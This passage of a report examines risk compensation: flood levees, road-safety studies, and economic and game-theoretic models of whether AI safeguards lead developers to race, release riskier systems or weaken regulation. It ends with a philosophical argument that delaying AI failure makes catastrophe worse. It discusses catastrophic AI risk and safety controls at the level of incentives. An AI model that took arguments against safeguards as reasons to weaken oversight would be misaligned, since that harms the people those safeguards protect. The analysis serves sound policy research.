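| The same share in the least prepared quarter of regions | 16% | 11% |
| Average damage in a severe flood | Baseline | 4.4–8.6% higher |
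| Expected annual damage to homes | About €10 billion | About €4.5 billion |

Both channels of the levee effect operate in the model, and a severe flood does more damage on average with the stronger dikes. But expected annual damage still falls by more than half. The benefit would disappear only if every flood did about 2.2 times as much damage as it does in the model with the stronger dikes. The effect varies by region, and damage in a severe flood rises by at least 10% in a quarter of regions and doubles in a few.

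The result depends on the model's assumptions. The only data the researchers could find on how population responds to both floods and protection came from the Netherlands, which may not resemble Bulgaria or Italy. In a test on three countries, however, doubling that response raised flood damage by only about 6%. The damage figures leave out deaths and lost business, which could grow faster than damage to homes. An annual average also gives little weight to very rare events. In the London area, a 1,000-year flood would cause €22 million more damage per square kilometre under the better-protected scenario.

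A real levee system on the Mississippi gives a similar overall result, though it leaves some people clearly worse off. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a study, led by the geologist Nicholas Pinter, of the Sny Island levee district in Illinois and Missouri. The researchers modelled floods of four sizes, with and without the levees, and allowed for levee failure. The levees prevented about $51 million of damage a year, mostly to farming. Yet up to a third of the homes behind them faced a higher risk than they would have without the levees, because a levee failure is so destructive. The levees also raised modelled flood levels in the town of Hannibal, Missouri, by up to eight feet.

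The Sny comparison uses the same buildings in both cases, so it leaves out any new construction that the levees attracted. It shows that even if nobody changes their behaviour, expected damage can fall for a district while rising for many people in it.

None of these studies shows that flood protection raised expected annual damage across a whole region. A net increase is most plausible in a place like eastern New Orleans, where there was little to damage before the levees and almost anything built afterwards added to expected damage. Older districts gained protection from the same project, so the total for the city could have risen or fallen. Pinter similarly advises that new levees suit places where people and valuable buildings are already concentrated. He calls the levee at Natomas, near Sacramento, a mistake because it opened largely undeveloped land to billions of dollars of construction.

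### Peltzman and car safety rules

Building behind a levee usually involves governments, developers and banks. Road safety research asks whether an individual who becomes safer also becomes less careful.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). In the 1960s, American regulators began to require safety features in new cars, such as seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman objected that these estimates assumed people would keep driving the same way. Drivers want to arrive sooner as well as avoid crashes. If a crash is less likely to kill them, driving fast is less dangerous for them, so they may do more of it.

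Peltzman fitted a statistical model to American road deaths from 1947 to 1965, before federal car safety rules took effect, and used it to predict deaths in later years. Actual deaths were about as high as predicted, which suggested that the rules had saved no lives overall. The yearly figures also suggested fewer deaths among people in cars but more among pedestrians. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so more pedestrian deaths would be expected if drivers had become more reckless. Comparisons between states did not show the same shift.

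Even taken at face value, this finding shows full compensation, meaning that the safety gain disappeared but total deaths did not rise above their expected level. It would still be a bad result for pedestrians, who would bear the added risk from drivers' faster journeys.

Later researchers challenged the finding. John Graham and Steven Garber, in *Evaluating the Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1984), showed that it depended on the form of the statistical model, and that other reasonable forms implied the rules had saved lives. In *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), Leon Robertson compared cars built before and after the standards. Occupants of the newer cars were less likely to die, and Robertson found no offsetting increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. This comparison is better evidence than a national trend because drivers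 of old and new cars used the same roads in the same years, though people who buy new cars may still differ from those who drive old ones.

### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he proposed that people have a target level of risk, which depends on what they expect to gain and lose from risky and cautious behaviour. They adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches this target. If a road becomes safer, drivers go faster or pay less attention until the risk feels the same. On this view, safety equipment has no lasting effect on the accident rate unless it also changes how much risk people want to take.

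Wilde's favourite evidence came from a taxi company in Munich. Some of its cars had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver steer while braking hard, and others of the same make did not. Over three years, the cars with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents. Sensors and observers recorded their drivers taking corners more sharply, keeping less accurately to their lanes and leaving smaller gaps. This is a strong case of compensation, because the drivers worked for the same company in the same city, and the researchers recorded how they drove as well as how often they crashed. But taxi drivers may compensate more than other drivers, because they earn more by driving faster and drive enough to learn what the brakes allow.

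With other measures, drivers kept much of the safety gain. In *Driver Reaction to a Technical Safety Measure*, Kåre Rumar and colleagues (1976) found that Swedish drivers with studded tyres took icy bends faster than drivers without them. But they used only part of the extra grip and so kept a larger margin of safety. If they had held their risk constant, as a thermostat holds temperature, they would have driven fast enough to lose that extra margin.

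Wilde's theory is also hard to test because nobody can observe the target level of risk directly. If accidents fall after a safety measure, a defender can say that the target must have fallen too. Unless researchers can measure the target separately, the theory fits almost any result.

### Tests with seat belts, helmets and masks

Seat-belt laws allow a better test because they change many people's habits at once. When Newfoundland made belts compulsory in 1982, the share of drivers wearing them rose from about a sixth to more than three quarters. In *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking* (1984), Adrian Lund and Paul Zador compared drivers there before and after the law with drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Lund and Zador found no sign that the newly belted drivers took more risks in their speed, following distance, or behaviour at junctions and yellow lights.

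In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav followed belt use and road deaths across all American states, using the timing of the laws to separate the effect of belts from other differences between states. More belt use led to fewer deaths overall. If belts made drivers careless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen, but Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence that they did. The number of lives saved was still well below the government's estimate. One possible reason is that drivers compensated for belts by taking more risks, but another is that the most reckless drivers are often the last to start wearing them.

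A go-kart experiment by Frederick Streff and Scott Geller (1988) suggests why some studies miss the effect. People who wore a belt throughout drove no faster than people who never wore one. But those who first drove without a belt and then put one on sped up compared with those who never wore one. The change in safety may matter more than its level, perhaps because people notice only the change. If so, compensation could be strongest just after a safety measure is introduced and weaken as people get used to it. A small experiment on a closed track can't show how long that would take on a public road.

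In *Bicycle Helmets and Risky Behaviour* (2019), Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of whether wearing a helmet is linked to riskier behaviour. Eighteen gave no support for a link, three were mixed, and two supported it. In many of the studies, helmet wearers behaved more safely. But cautious people are more likely to buy a helmet in the first place, so this doesn't show that helmets make people careful, and the selection could also hide a modest amount of risk compensation.

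Random assignment avoids that problem. Some officials feared that people in masks would neglect other precautions against Covid-19. In *Is Risk Compensation Threatening Public Health in the Covid-19 Pandemic?* (2020), Eleni Mantzari, James Rubin and Theresa Marteau found six experiments, covering more than 2,000 households, that tested masks against respiratory infections and also recorded hand hygiene. Masks did not make people wash their hands less, and in two of the experiments the mask groups reported washing them more. But none of the six was designed to test risk compensation, and none measured whether people kept their distance, which was a large part of the officials' concern.

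### Hedlund's four factors

James Hedlund, a former official at the US road-safety agency, tried to explain why compensation appears in some cases and not in others. *Risky Business* (2000), Hedlund's review of the research, identifies four factors:

1. **Visibility.** People can respond only to a safety measure they know about. Few drivers know how their steering column would behave in a crash.
2. **Perceived effect.** The measure has to make a difference that people notice, either in how the activity feels or in how safe they think they are. A driver can feel studded tyres grip the road, while a belt changes little until a crash.
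3. **Motive.** People need something to gain from riskier behaviour, such as time, money or excitement. Someone who already drives at a comfortable speed may have no use for extra safety.
4. **Control.** People need the freedom to change what they do. A factory worker whose machine runs at a fixed speed can't speed it up after the employer fits a guard.

All four factors favoured compensation among the Munich taxi drivers. They knew which cars had the new brakes, could feel the difference, gained from shorter trips and chose how to drive. In the mask experiments the motive was weak, because skipping a hand wash saves very little. The factors also fit the levee cases. Everyone can see a levee, people learn from official certification that it works, and cheap flat land gives developers a strong motive to build. Control varied more, since Dade County limited where developers could build and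 New Orleans did not.

The four factors help identify where compensation is likely, but are of little use in estimating its size. They are also easier to apply once the outcome is known. Before the Newfoundland study, one could have argued that drivers should compensate for wearing seat belts, because they notice every time they fasten one, want to save time and can choose their speed.

### When the response exceeds the gain

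Most road studies measure how people drive but not how much. Safer cars and roads could also increase traffic, just as safer aircraft helped bring more passengers. American road figures put a limit on how much harm this could have done. Between 1966 and 2019, according to the US road-safety agency, deaths per mile fell to about a fifth, while miles driven grew about 3.5-fold. Total deaths fell from about 51,000 to 36,000 a year. Even if safety had caused all the growth in driving, which is very unlikely, driving would have had to grow fivefold to cancel the gain. Better medical care and drink-driving laws also helped reduce deaths, so vehicle safety rules explain only part of the decline.

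The evidence from levees and road safety suggests that people often offset part of a safety gain by taking more risk, and sometimes offset none of it. They less often offset all of it, and good evidence that they more than offset it is rarer still. One would partly expect this of people who bear the risk themselves. A driver who gets better brakes may use some of the extra safety to drive faster, but usually has little reason to end up in more danger than before.

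A larger response is more plausible when a measure enables something people were hardly doing before, as the levees did in eastern New Orleans, or when the people who gain don't bear the harm. According to Pinter, developers and the local tax base benefit from a project like Natomas, while residents and taxpayers are left with the remaining risk. An AI company that releases a model it had withheld may be in a similar position, so the small responses found among cyclists and drivers wearing seat belts are a poor guide to what it will do.

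## Models of how a developer responds to a safety gain

Economists and political scientists have built models of how an AI developer might respond to a better safeguard. They assume the developer has certain aims and work out what it would do if its system became safer. The models show which facts the size of the response depends on, but they don't predict the size.

### One developer without rivals

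The economist Philip Trammell set out the simplest of these models in *Notes on risk compensation*. In it, a single developer decides how capable a system to deploy, or how widely to deploy it. The system then either causes a catastrophe that nobody survives or is safe.

C stands for capability or extent of deployment, and C = 0 is the highest level that carries no risk. S stands for the safety work that people outside the company have already done. The chance of survival is

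P = exp(−C/S)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. More capability lowers the chance of survival, and more safety work raises it for any given C above zero.

If the world survives, the developer receives C + k. Trammell measures C in units of the developer's own benefit, so one more unit of C is worth exactly one more unit to it. The constant k is the value it places on a world without the system, compared with a catastrophe, which counts as zero. The developer therefore maximises

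U = P × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the payoff after survival at the proportional rate 1/(C + k), and lowers the chance of survival at the proportional rate 1/S. The developer keeps raising C until these are equal, which happens when C + k = S. Its best choice is therefore C = S − k if S is greater than k, and C = 0 otherwise. Putting C = S − k back into the survival formula gives

P = exp(−(1 − k/S))

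If the developer prefers a world without its system to a catastrophe (k is positive), P falls as S rises, so more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely.

When k = 1, the developer deploys nothing dangerous at S = 1, and survival is certain. At S = 2 it chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is 0.61. At S = 4 it chooses C = 3, and the chance drops to 0.47 because C has tripled while S has only doubled. If the developer had doubled C, the chance would have stayed at 0.61, and if it had kept C at 1, the chance would have risen to 0.78.

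The developer does so because k makes it cautious, and k stays the same while the possible gains grow. The ordinary world it would have had anyway makes up half of what it would lose in a catastrophe at S = 2, but only a quarter at S = 4. If k were 0, the developer would exactly double C each time S doubled, and the chance of survival would stay at 0.37 at every level of safety.

The developer accepts more risk because its expected payoff rises from 1.21 at S = 2 to 1.89 at S = 4.

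The result depends heavily on the survival formula, in which safety work makes each increase in capability reduce the chance of survival by a smaller proportion. At S = 2, each extra unit of C multiplies the chance of survival by 0.61, while at S = 4 it multiplies it by 0.78. Some safety work may not have this effect. A measure might make a moderately capable system much safer while doing little for a more powerful one, which would give the developer less reason to move to the more powerful system.

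The order of events also matters, because Trammell's developer chooses C after seeing how much safety work others have done. If it had already committed to a system, more safety work would make that system safer. Real developers fall somewhere in between because they take time to adjust, and total risk is lower until they do. The model also leaves out what economists call crowding out, where the developer may do less safety work of its own when outsiders do more.

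### A limit on capability

So far, C could rise without limit. Suppose instead that it can't go above 3, perhaps because the developer has no more computing power or would gain nothing further from a more capable system.

| Safety work (S) | C without a limit | Survival without a limit | C with a limit of 3 | Survival with a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
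| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

With the limit, the chance of survival falls until the developer reaches the limit and then rises, because the developer can no longer use further safety work to justify more capability. S has to reach 6 before survival returns to its level at S = 2, and about 300 before survival reaches 99%.

Trammell uses the limit to explain why risk compensation is stronger in some activities than in others. Airlines have little to gain from recklessness, so they are close to their limit. Going slightly faster may win a race, so fear of crashing keeps a racing driver well below the speed that would otherwise be best. Heroin is a more extreme case, killing fewer people than alcohol largely because its danger puts most people off. Trammell argues that if heroin became as safe as alcohol, more people might eventually use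 it than now drink, and it would then kill more people than alcohol does.

The commenter who doubted that AI developers were showing "meaningful restraint" implied that C was already at its limit. If so, the developer is on the rising part of the curve and all safety work helps. The commenter also suggested that if most developers are holding back, the greatest danger may come from the one that thinks the risk is lowest. A model with one developer can't represent this. Much safety research helps people agree on how large the risk is, which could restrain the least worried developer even as it reassures others.

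The effect of misjudgement depends on what the developer misjudges. Suppose it always believes that there is twice as much safety work as there is. With k = 1 and no limit, survival is then only 0.22 at S = 2 and 0.17 at S = 4. This error makes every level of S much more dangerous, but doubling S still cuts the chance of survival by 22%, the same proportion as for a developer that judges correctly. Compensation is stronger if the developer overestimates the improvement itself. If it correctly judges S to be 2 but then mistakes a rise to 4 for a rise to 6, it chooses C = 5 and survival falls to 0.29. If it doesn't notice the improvement, it leaves C at 1 and survival rises to 0.78.

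To apply the model to a real company, one would need to know how much further the company would go if safety were no concern, because a safeguard could not lead it to go beyond that point. One would also need to know whether the safeguard works on the more powerful systems the company has been holding back, or only on those it already sells.

### The dangerous valley

In Trammell's model, the developer loses everything in a catastrophe, like everyone else, but most AI accidents and crimes would harm the developer far less than they would harm the rest of society. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" that can result, a range of safety levels in which release benefits the developer but is still harmful to society on balance.

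In this model, alignment means how far an AI system acts as its developer intended. If alignment is very poor, even a selfish company won't release the system, because the likely catastrophe would cost it more than it could earn. If alignment is very good, the company releases the system and society is mostly safe. At levels in between, the company releases the system even though the risk is too high for everyone else.

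Suppose release is worth 10 to the developer and 10 to society, and that in a catastrophe the developer would lose 100 and society 1,000. The developer gains from release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, since 10% of 100 is 10, but society gains only if the chance is below 1%.

| Chance of catastrophe if released | Developer's expected net gain from release | Decision | Expected catastrophe damage to society | Society's net result |
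|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 | Withhold | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | +5 | Release | 50 | −40 |
| 0.5% | +9.5 | Release | 5 | +5 |

Cutting the risk from 20% to 5% makes the system four times safer but leaves society worse off by 40. A further cut to 0.5% leaves society better off than if the company had kept the system to itself. Even then, the safeguard has raised total risk, because expected damage has gone from zero to 5.

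The valley exists because the developer's break-even risk is higher than society's. The difference is large in the example because it assumes that nobody outside the company gains from release. If users gained another 40, society's total benefit would be 50 and it would break even at 5%. If the total benefit reached 100, society would break even at 10%, the same as the developer, and the valley would disappear. With still larger public benefits, a self-interested developer would be too cautious.

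If lawsuits raised the cost of a catastrophe to the developer from 100 to 500, the developer would release the system only if the risk was below 2%. That would remove most of the valley even if the system became no safer.

Guest and colleagues point out that alignment also makes a system more useful, because it does what the developer wants. This can widen the valley, because the research that reduces the risk also raises the level of risk the developer will accept. If it doubles the developer's gain from 10 to 20, for example, the developer will accept any risk below 20%.

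The argument assumes that the developer judges the risk fairly accurately, although a company could also enter the valley by mistake. The argument also applies to training a powerful model, not just releasing one, since a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous before the public has access to it. Regulators, and anyone else whose worries were delaying the system, could respond to a safety gain in the same way. Guest and colleagues think that alignment should remain a priority and that governments could manage the problem, for example by licensing risky releases.

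A company's accounts, insurance and legal liability would give some idea of what it stands to lose. The benefits to users are harder to measure, and the chance of catastrophe is harder still. Mistaking a 5% chance of catastrophe for 0.5% would make a bad release look like a good one.

### Two developers and one decision

Competition can create a valley even when each developer bears its full share of the harm. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses a game to analyse the choice to start recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better successor. The paper wasn't intended as a study of safeguards, but its game shows what happens as the risk falls.

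Two players each choose whether to proceed. A player that proceeds gains 1 and causes expected damage of r to both players. If both proceed, each receives 1 − 2r. If neither does, each receives zero.

| Expected damage per project (r) | What each player does | Each player's result |
|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | Holds back | 0 |
| 3/4 | Proceeds | −1/2 |
| 1/4 | Proceeds | +1/2 |

When the damage r is 3/2, proceeding harms a player more than it benefits them, even before counting the harm to the other player. If a safeguard halves r to 3/4, each player gains 1/4 by proceeding, whatever the other does. Both therefore proceed and end up worse off than if they had agreed to hold back, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player proceeds when r is below 1, but if both proceed, they benefit only when r is below 1/2. With ten players, r would have to be below 1/10 for all of them to benefit.

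This result requires the two projects' risks to add together. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which recursive self-improvement is either always disastrous or always harmless, so a second project adds no danger to the first. If both proceed, each receives 1 − r, which is 1/4 at r = 3/4, and the valley disappears.

But at r = 3/2, both players may hold back, or both may proceed and lose 1/2 each, because a player that expects the other to proceed can't avoid the danger by holding back. If both would proceed anyway, a safeguard reduces a risk they were already taking. Conitzer thinks the right model is probably somewhere between the two extremes. Applying either model would require estimates of how much a second project adds to the danger of the first, and of what each developer expects its rivals to do.

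### When rivals compete a safety gain away

Besides releasing or withholding a system, developers can usually release a weaker and safer version or a stronger and riskier one. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes how Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues model this choice. Their safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model plots the best performance a company can reach at each level of safety.

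Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to make AI systems safer and share it with every company. A company could keep its system's performance the same and be safer, or it could build a more powerful system at the old level of risk. If more performance helps it beat its rivals, it has a reason to choose the more powerful system, and so do they. They may all end up running as much risk as before, with none of them further ahead of the others.

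Competition can't erase a safety gain once companies reach what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where extra performance is too expensive to be worth pursuing. Trammell's limit on C is the same idea. Safety research therefore helps most reliably when companies are reckless, because reckless companies are already at the boundary. A small safety gain is more likely to disappear among companies that have been holding back on performance. The boundary could also move if safety research helped companies develop more powerful technology.

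In the SPT model, a safety improvement raises total risk only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination "highly unlikely to apply in practice", and regards a net rise in risk as much less likely than a lost safety gain.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, finds a net increase in risk over a wider range of conditions. It models two states racing to deploy a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, at level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster.

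Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses an amount between 0 and 1, which the paper calls enmity. With an enmity of 0.3, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster.

In the paper's low-enmity example, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. Their choices depend on the full risk, which is the chance that deploying a state's most powerful version causes a disaster. A weaker version always carries a 5% risk. The last column shows the overall chance that the race ends in disaster, derived from the paper's rules and parameters.

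| Full risk | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version | About 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits; if they draw level, both use the most powerful version | About 9% |
| 15% | Both always use their most powerful version | About 16% |
| 5% | Both always use their most powerful version | About 5% |

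Cutting the most powerful version's risk from 25% to 15% roughly quadruples the overall chance of disaster. Even a cut to 5% leaves that chance slightly higher than it was at 25%. The chance jumps at thresholds of about 20% and 17%, where the states switch to a riskier strategy. Away from these thresholds, a safety gain has no effect above 20% and lowers the chance of disaster below it. These figures are a best case, because when the states could settle into more than one stable pattern of behaviour, the paper uses the one with the lowest risk.

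The result comes from making only the most powerful version safer. The weaker version stays as risky as before, so it loses its main attraction, which was its relative safety. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by improving a less powerful version, which would encourage states to use it instead. They also suggest that it may be better to delay sharing a small safety advance until researchers can reduce the risk substantially.

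In the model, reducing enmity between states never raises total risk and often lowers it. But making their most powerful technology safer is more likely to help when enmity is high, because states are then already more willing to use it. Close allies with a dangerous technology are more restrained, so a safety gain can increase their willingness to use it by more.

A state that has fallen behind may also take more risks than one that is level with its rival, if it would hate to lose and still has a reasonable chance of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural support. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier actions. This supports the assumption that competition pushes people towards risk, but it doesn't show how they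 would respond to a new safeguard.

A safety gain is most likely to disappear when a stronger system is available, the safeguard also makes that system safer, and the extra strength improves the chance of winning. The last condition is probably the hardest to measure. Researchers could count how many customers a company gains when its model becomes slightly better than a rival's, but that may be of little use for judging a race for military advantage.

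Developers can also lose the gain by spending less on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of computing power changes the way competitors divide their spending between safety and performance. If a company treats outside safety work as a substitute for its own, it can move money from safety to performance without anyone noticing a change in the product's overall risk. Testing for this would require data on company budgets as well as the properties of released models.

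### Less danger and faster safety research

Some safety gains can encourage restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

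Three numbers describe the incentives, if the danger is the same anywhere above the threshold. The speed of safety progress, g, is a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises, and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises. The hazard h is the rate at which disaster strikes while a firm is above the threshold. For firms that start level with each other and with the threshold:

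- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), they race, and can't sustain a safe pace.
- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, they can sustain the safe pace, and racing at all times is no longer stable.

If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At h = 1.2, the firms can keep to the safety threshold, and there is no disaster. If a safeguard makes the danger zone two thirds less dangerous, cutting h to 0.4, the firms race into it and stay there. The chance of disaster is then 33% in each unit of time, and a disaster is certain if the race goes on long enough.

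Faster safety research has the opposite effect. If g rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and firms facing a hazard of 0.4 can keep to the safe pace again. That pace is then nearly full speed, so a firm gains little by breaking away.

Applying this to a real safeguard means asking whether it makes an unsafe system less dangerous or lets developers safely build a more capable one. A filter that stops most attacks but leaves a chance of disaster looks more like a fall in h. A lasting increase in how fast researchers learn to control new models is a rise in g. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival finds out. Someone would therefore also have to measure firms' progress on unreleased models.

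In the model, only fear of a shared disaster holds the firms back. They ignore harm to anyone else, and no government limits their speed. Fudenberg and Koh note that a safe pace would be easier to maintain if the firms cared about that harm.

Safeguards may also help during a race but leave most of the risk in place. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies moving from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every company used 25% of its computing power for safety research instead of 5%, the chance would fall to 53.6%. A shared limit on how much they spend on making models more capable would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%.

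Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The comparison between policies also depends on the amount that safety researchers learn in each extra month. Within the model, however, developers still have a reason to race if a safeguard doesn't limit their speed. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed.

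The companies in Gan's model race both because each wants to win the commercial prize and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Averaged over the order in which these two causes are removed, the contest for the prize explains 65% of the extra catastrophe risk from racing in the main scenario. That share falls to 44% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would therefore address only part of the problem, and the size of that part depends on the chance of catastrophe at full speed, which nobody knows well.

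### Safety standards that reduce safety

A government could try to prevent this by requiring a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that such a standard can lower safety, depending on which company has to meet it, even if nobody uses AI more or builds a more powerful system.

In their model, one company, the generalist, develops a general-purpose AI system, and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use such as medicine. The generalist first brings the system to some level of safety, and the specialist can then add more. Each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

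Suppose the two companies share revenue equally, and that revenue equals the final level of safety. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, because adding any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final level is therefore 0.5.

Now suppose the government requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, a level it already exceeds. The generalist can then stop investing in safety altogether, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist still earns slightly more by complying than by leaving the market, so it makes the entire safety investment itself and stops at 0.49.

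| Minimum standard | Safety added by generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but a weaker standard can reduce safety more. With equal revenue shares, a standard of 0.38 would still lead the generalist to stop investing, and final safety would fall by almost a quarter. A standard below 0.375 would change nothing, because the generalist would earn more by carrying on as before. The harmful standards are therefore those just below the level the companies were already meeting.

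A strong standard avoids this problem. Requiring 1 from the specialist alone doubles the final level of safety but takes away all the specialist's profit. Setting standards for both companies achieves the same level of safety, and both earn more than they did without regulation. Each would have invested more if it could trust the other to do the same, and the law can enforce such an agreement. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

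They prove that whenever both companies in this simple model receive part of the revenue, some weak standard for the specialist backfires. In a numerical example with three specialists, where companies choose performance as well as safety, a standard for specialists also backfired, lowering safety in two of the three uses and reducing total safety across them.

In this model, the product becomes less safe, so the argument's first premise, that the safeguard lowers the risk per use, is false. In the other models, the safeguard does make a given system safer, and someone responds by doing more with it.

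The result depends on the generalist moving first and the specialist being able to make up for what the generalist leaves out. A specialist may be able to do this for accuracy in a medical product, but a small company may be unable to fix a model's willingness to help with a cyberattack. In that case, the specialist might leave the market, and the generalist would have to keep investing if it wanted the revenue. The result also depends on customers paying for safety. If they don't, neither company has much reason to exceed the legal minimum, so a weak standard would displace little voluntary safety.

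To predict whether a proposed standard would backfire, a regulator would have to measure the safety of general-purpose models before and after specialists adapt them, and find out what each company spends on improving it. Measuring only the finished product isn't enough, because a product with a safety level of 0.5 could owe all of that to the specialist, or half of it to a generalist that is about to stop investing in safety.

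## The argument that safety delays failure and makes it worse

In most of the models so far, a safeguard raises total risk because a developer responds to it by taking on more danger. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that a safeguard can raise total risk even if nobody responds to it. If AI keeps getting more powerful and is bound to fail eventually, then postponing the failure means that the system will be more powerful when it fails and will do more damage. They present this as a puzzle because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is hard to believe, and they ask which step people would reject.

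### The doomed climber

The paper's subtitle, *A Climb to Armageddon?*, refers to its main example. You are watching a rock climber and are certain that she will fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks you for chalk. Chalk would improve her grip and let her climb higher, but she would still fall eventually. You shouldn't give it to her, because a fall now may break a few bones, while a fall from higher up may kill her.

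Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you expect the outcome to be.
3. The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't take it.

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The second premise allows for luck. A climber might fall a long way onto a pillow or a short way onto a spike, but the argument works as long as higher falls are worse on average.

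Unlike the earlier arguments, this one doesn't depend on fear of harm holding developers back. A company that was always going to build more powerful systems as fast as it could would still get further before its first disaster if safeguards delayed it. But the argument assumes that failure is certain, which is a much stronger assumption than any in the previous section. On a forum page carrying the abstract of the paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, one commenter asked whether this was "just assuming the conclusion".

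The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time, and locking doors doesn't make burglars more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues accept that aircraft checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and deadlier crashes, but think the benefits of mass air travel plainly outweigh the occasional crash. They would worry more if the industry were moving towards vehicles that carried millions of people.

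### Optimism, mitigation and holism

An optimist rejects the first premise. It isn't enough to say that safeguards will make disasters rarer, because a rarer disaster comes later and is therefore worse. The optimist has to believe that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this:

- Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, such as programmers, regulators or a switch that cuts the power, and there is a limit to how reliable these can be. They call this bottlenecking.
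- Near-perfect safety gets harder with each step, like hitting an ever smaller part of a dartboard, while doing damage takes no precision. This is the perfection barrier.
- Even if powerful AI helps defence as much as it helps attack, the balance will vary from time to time, and one bad period may be enough. This is equilibrium fluctuation.

The optimist needs the chance of failure to keep falling towards zero as power grows. Suppose it is 10% at the first level of power and halves at each level after that. A system could then keep gaining power forever with only a 19% chance of ever failing. But if human error kept the chance from dropping below 0.1% per level, failure would again be certain eventually, though it might take hundreds of levels.

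Mitigation targets the second premise. Even if we can't prevent a failure, we might limit the damage, as a net under the cliff would if the climber fell. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation faces the same bottlenecks as other safeguards, and that undoing harm is harder than preventing it. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing a stone, but smoothing them out would take extraordinary control, and some harms, such as death, can't be undone at all.

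They add that mitigation may change when failures happen, either by delaying them or by spreading them out so that some come earlier and others later. Spreading them out increases average damage if damage grows steeply with the level at which failure happens. If damage is the cube of the level, a failure that is certain to happen at level 3 causes damage of 27, while an even chance of failing at level 1 or level 5 causes average damage of 63. If damage equals the level, the average is 3 in both cases.

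The authors do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral against a virus that an AI system is about to spread, unless it encourages faster AI development. They also accept that handles bolted to the rock could be a great idea, since a climber can use them to avoid falling or to slow a fall.

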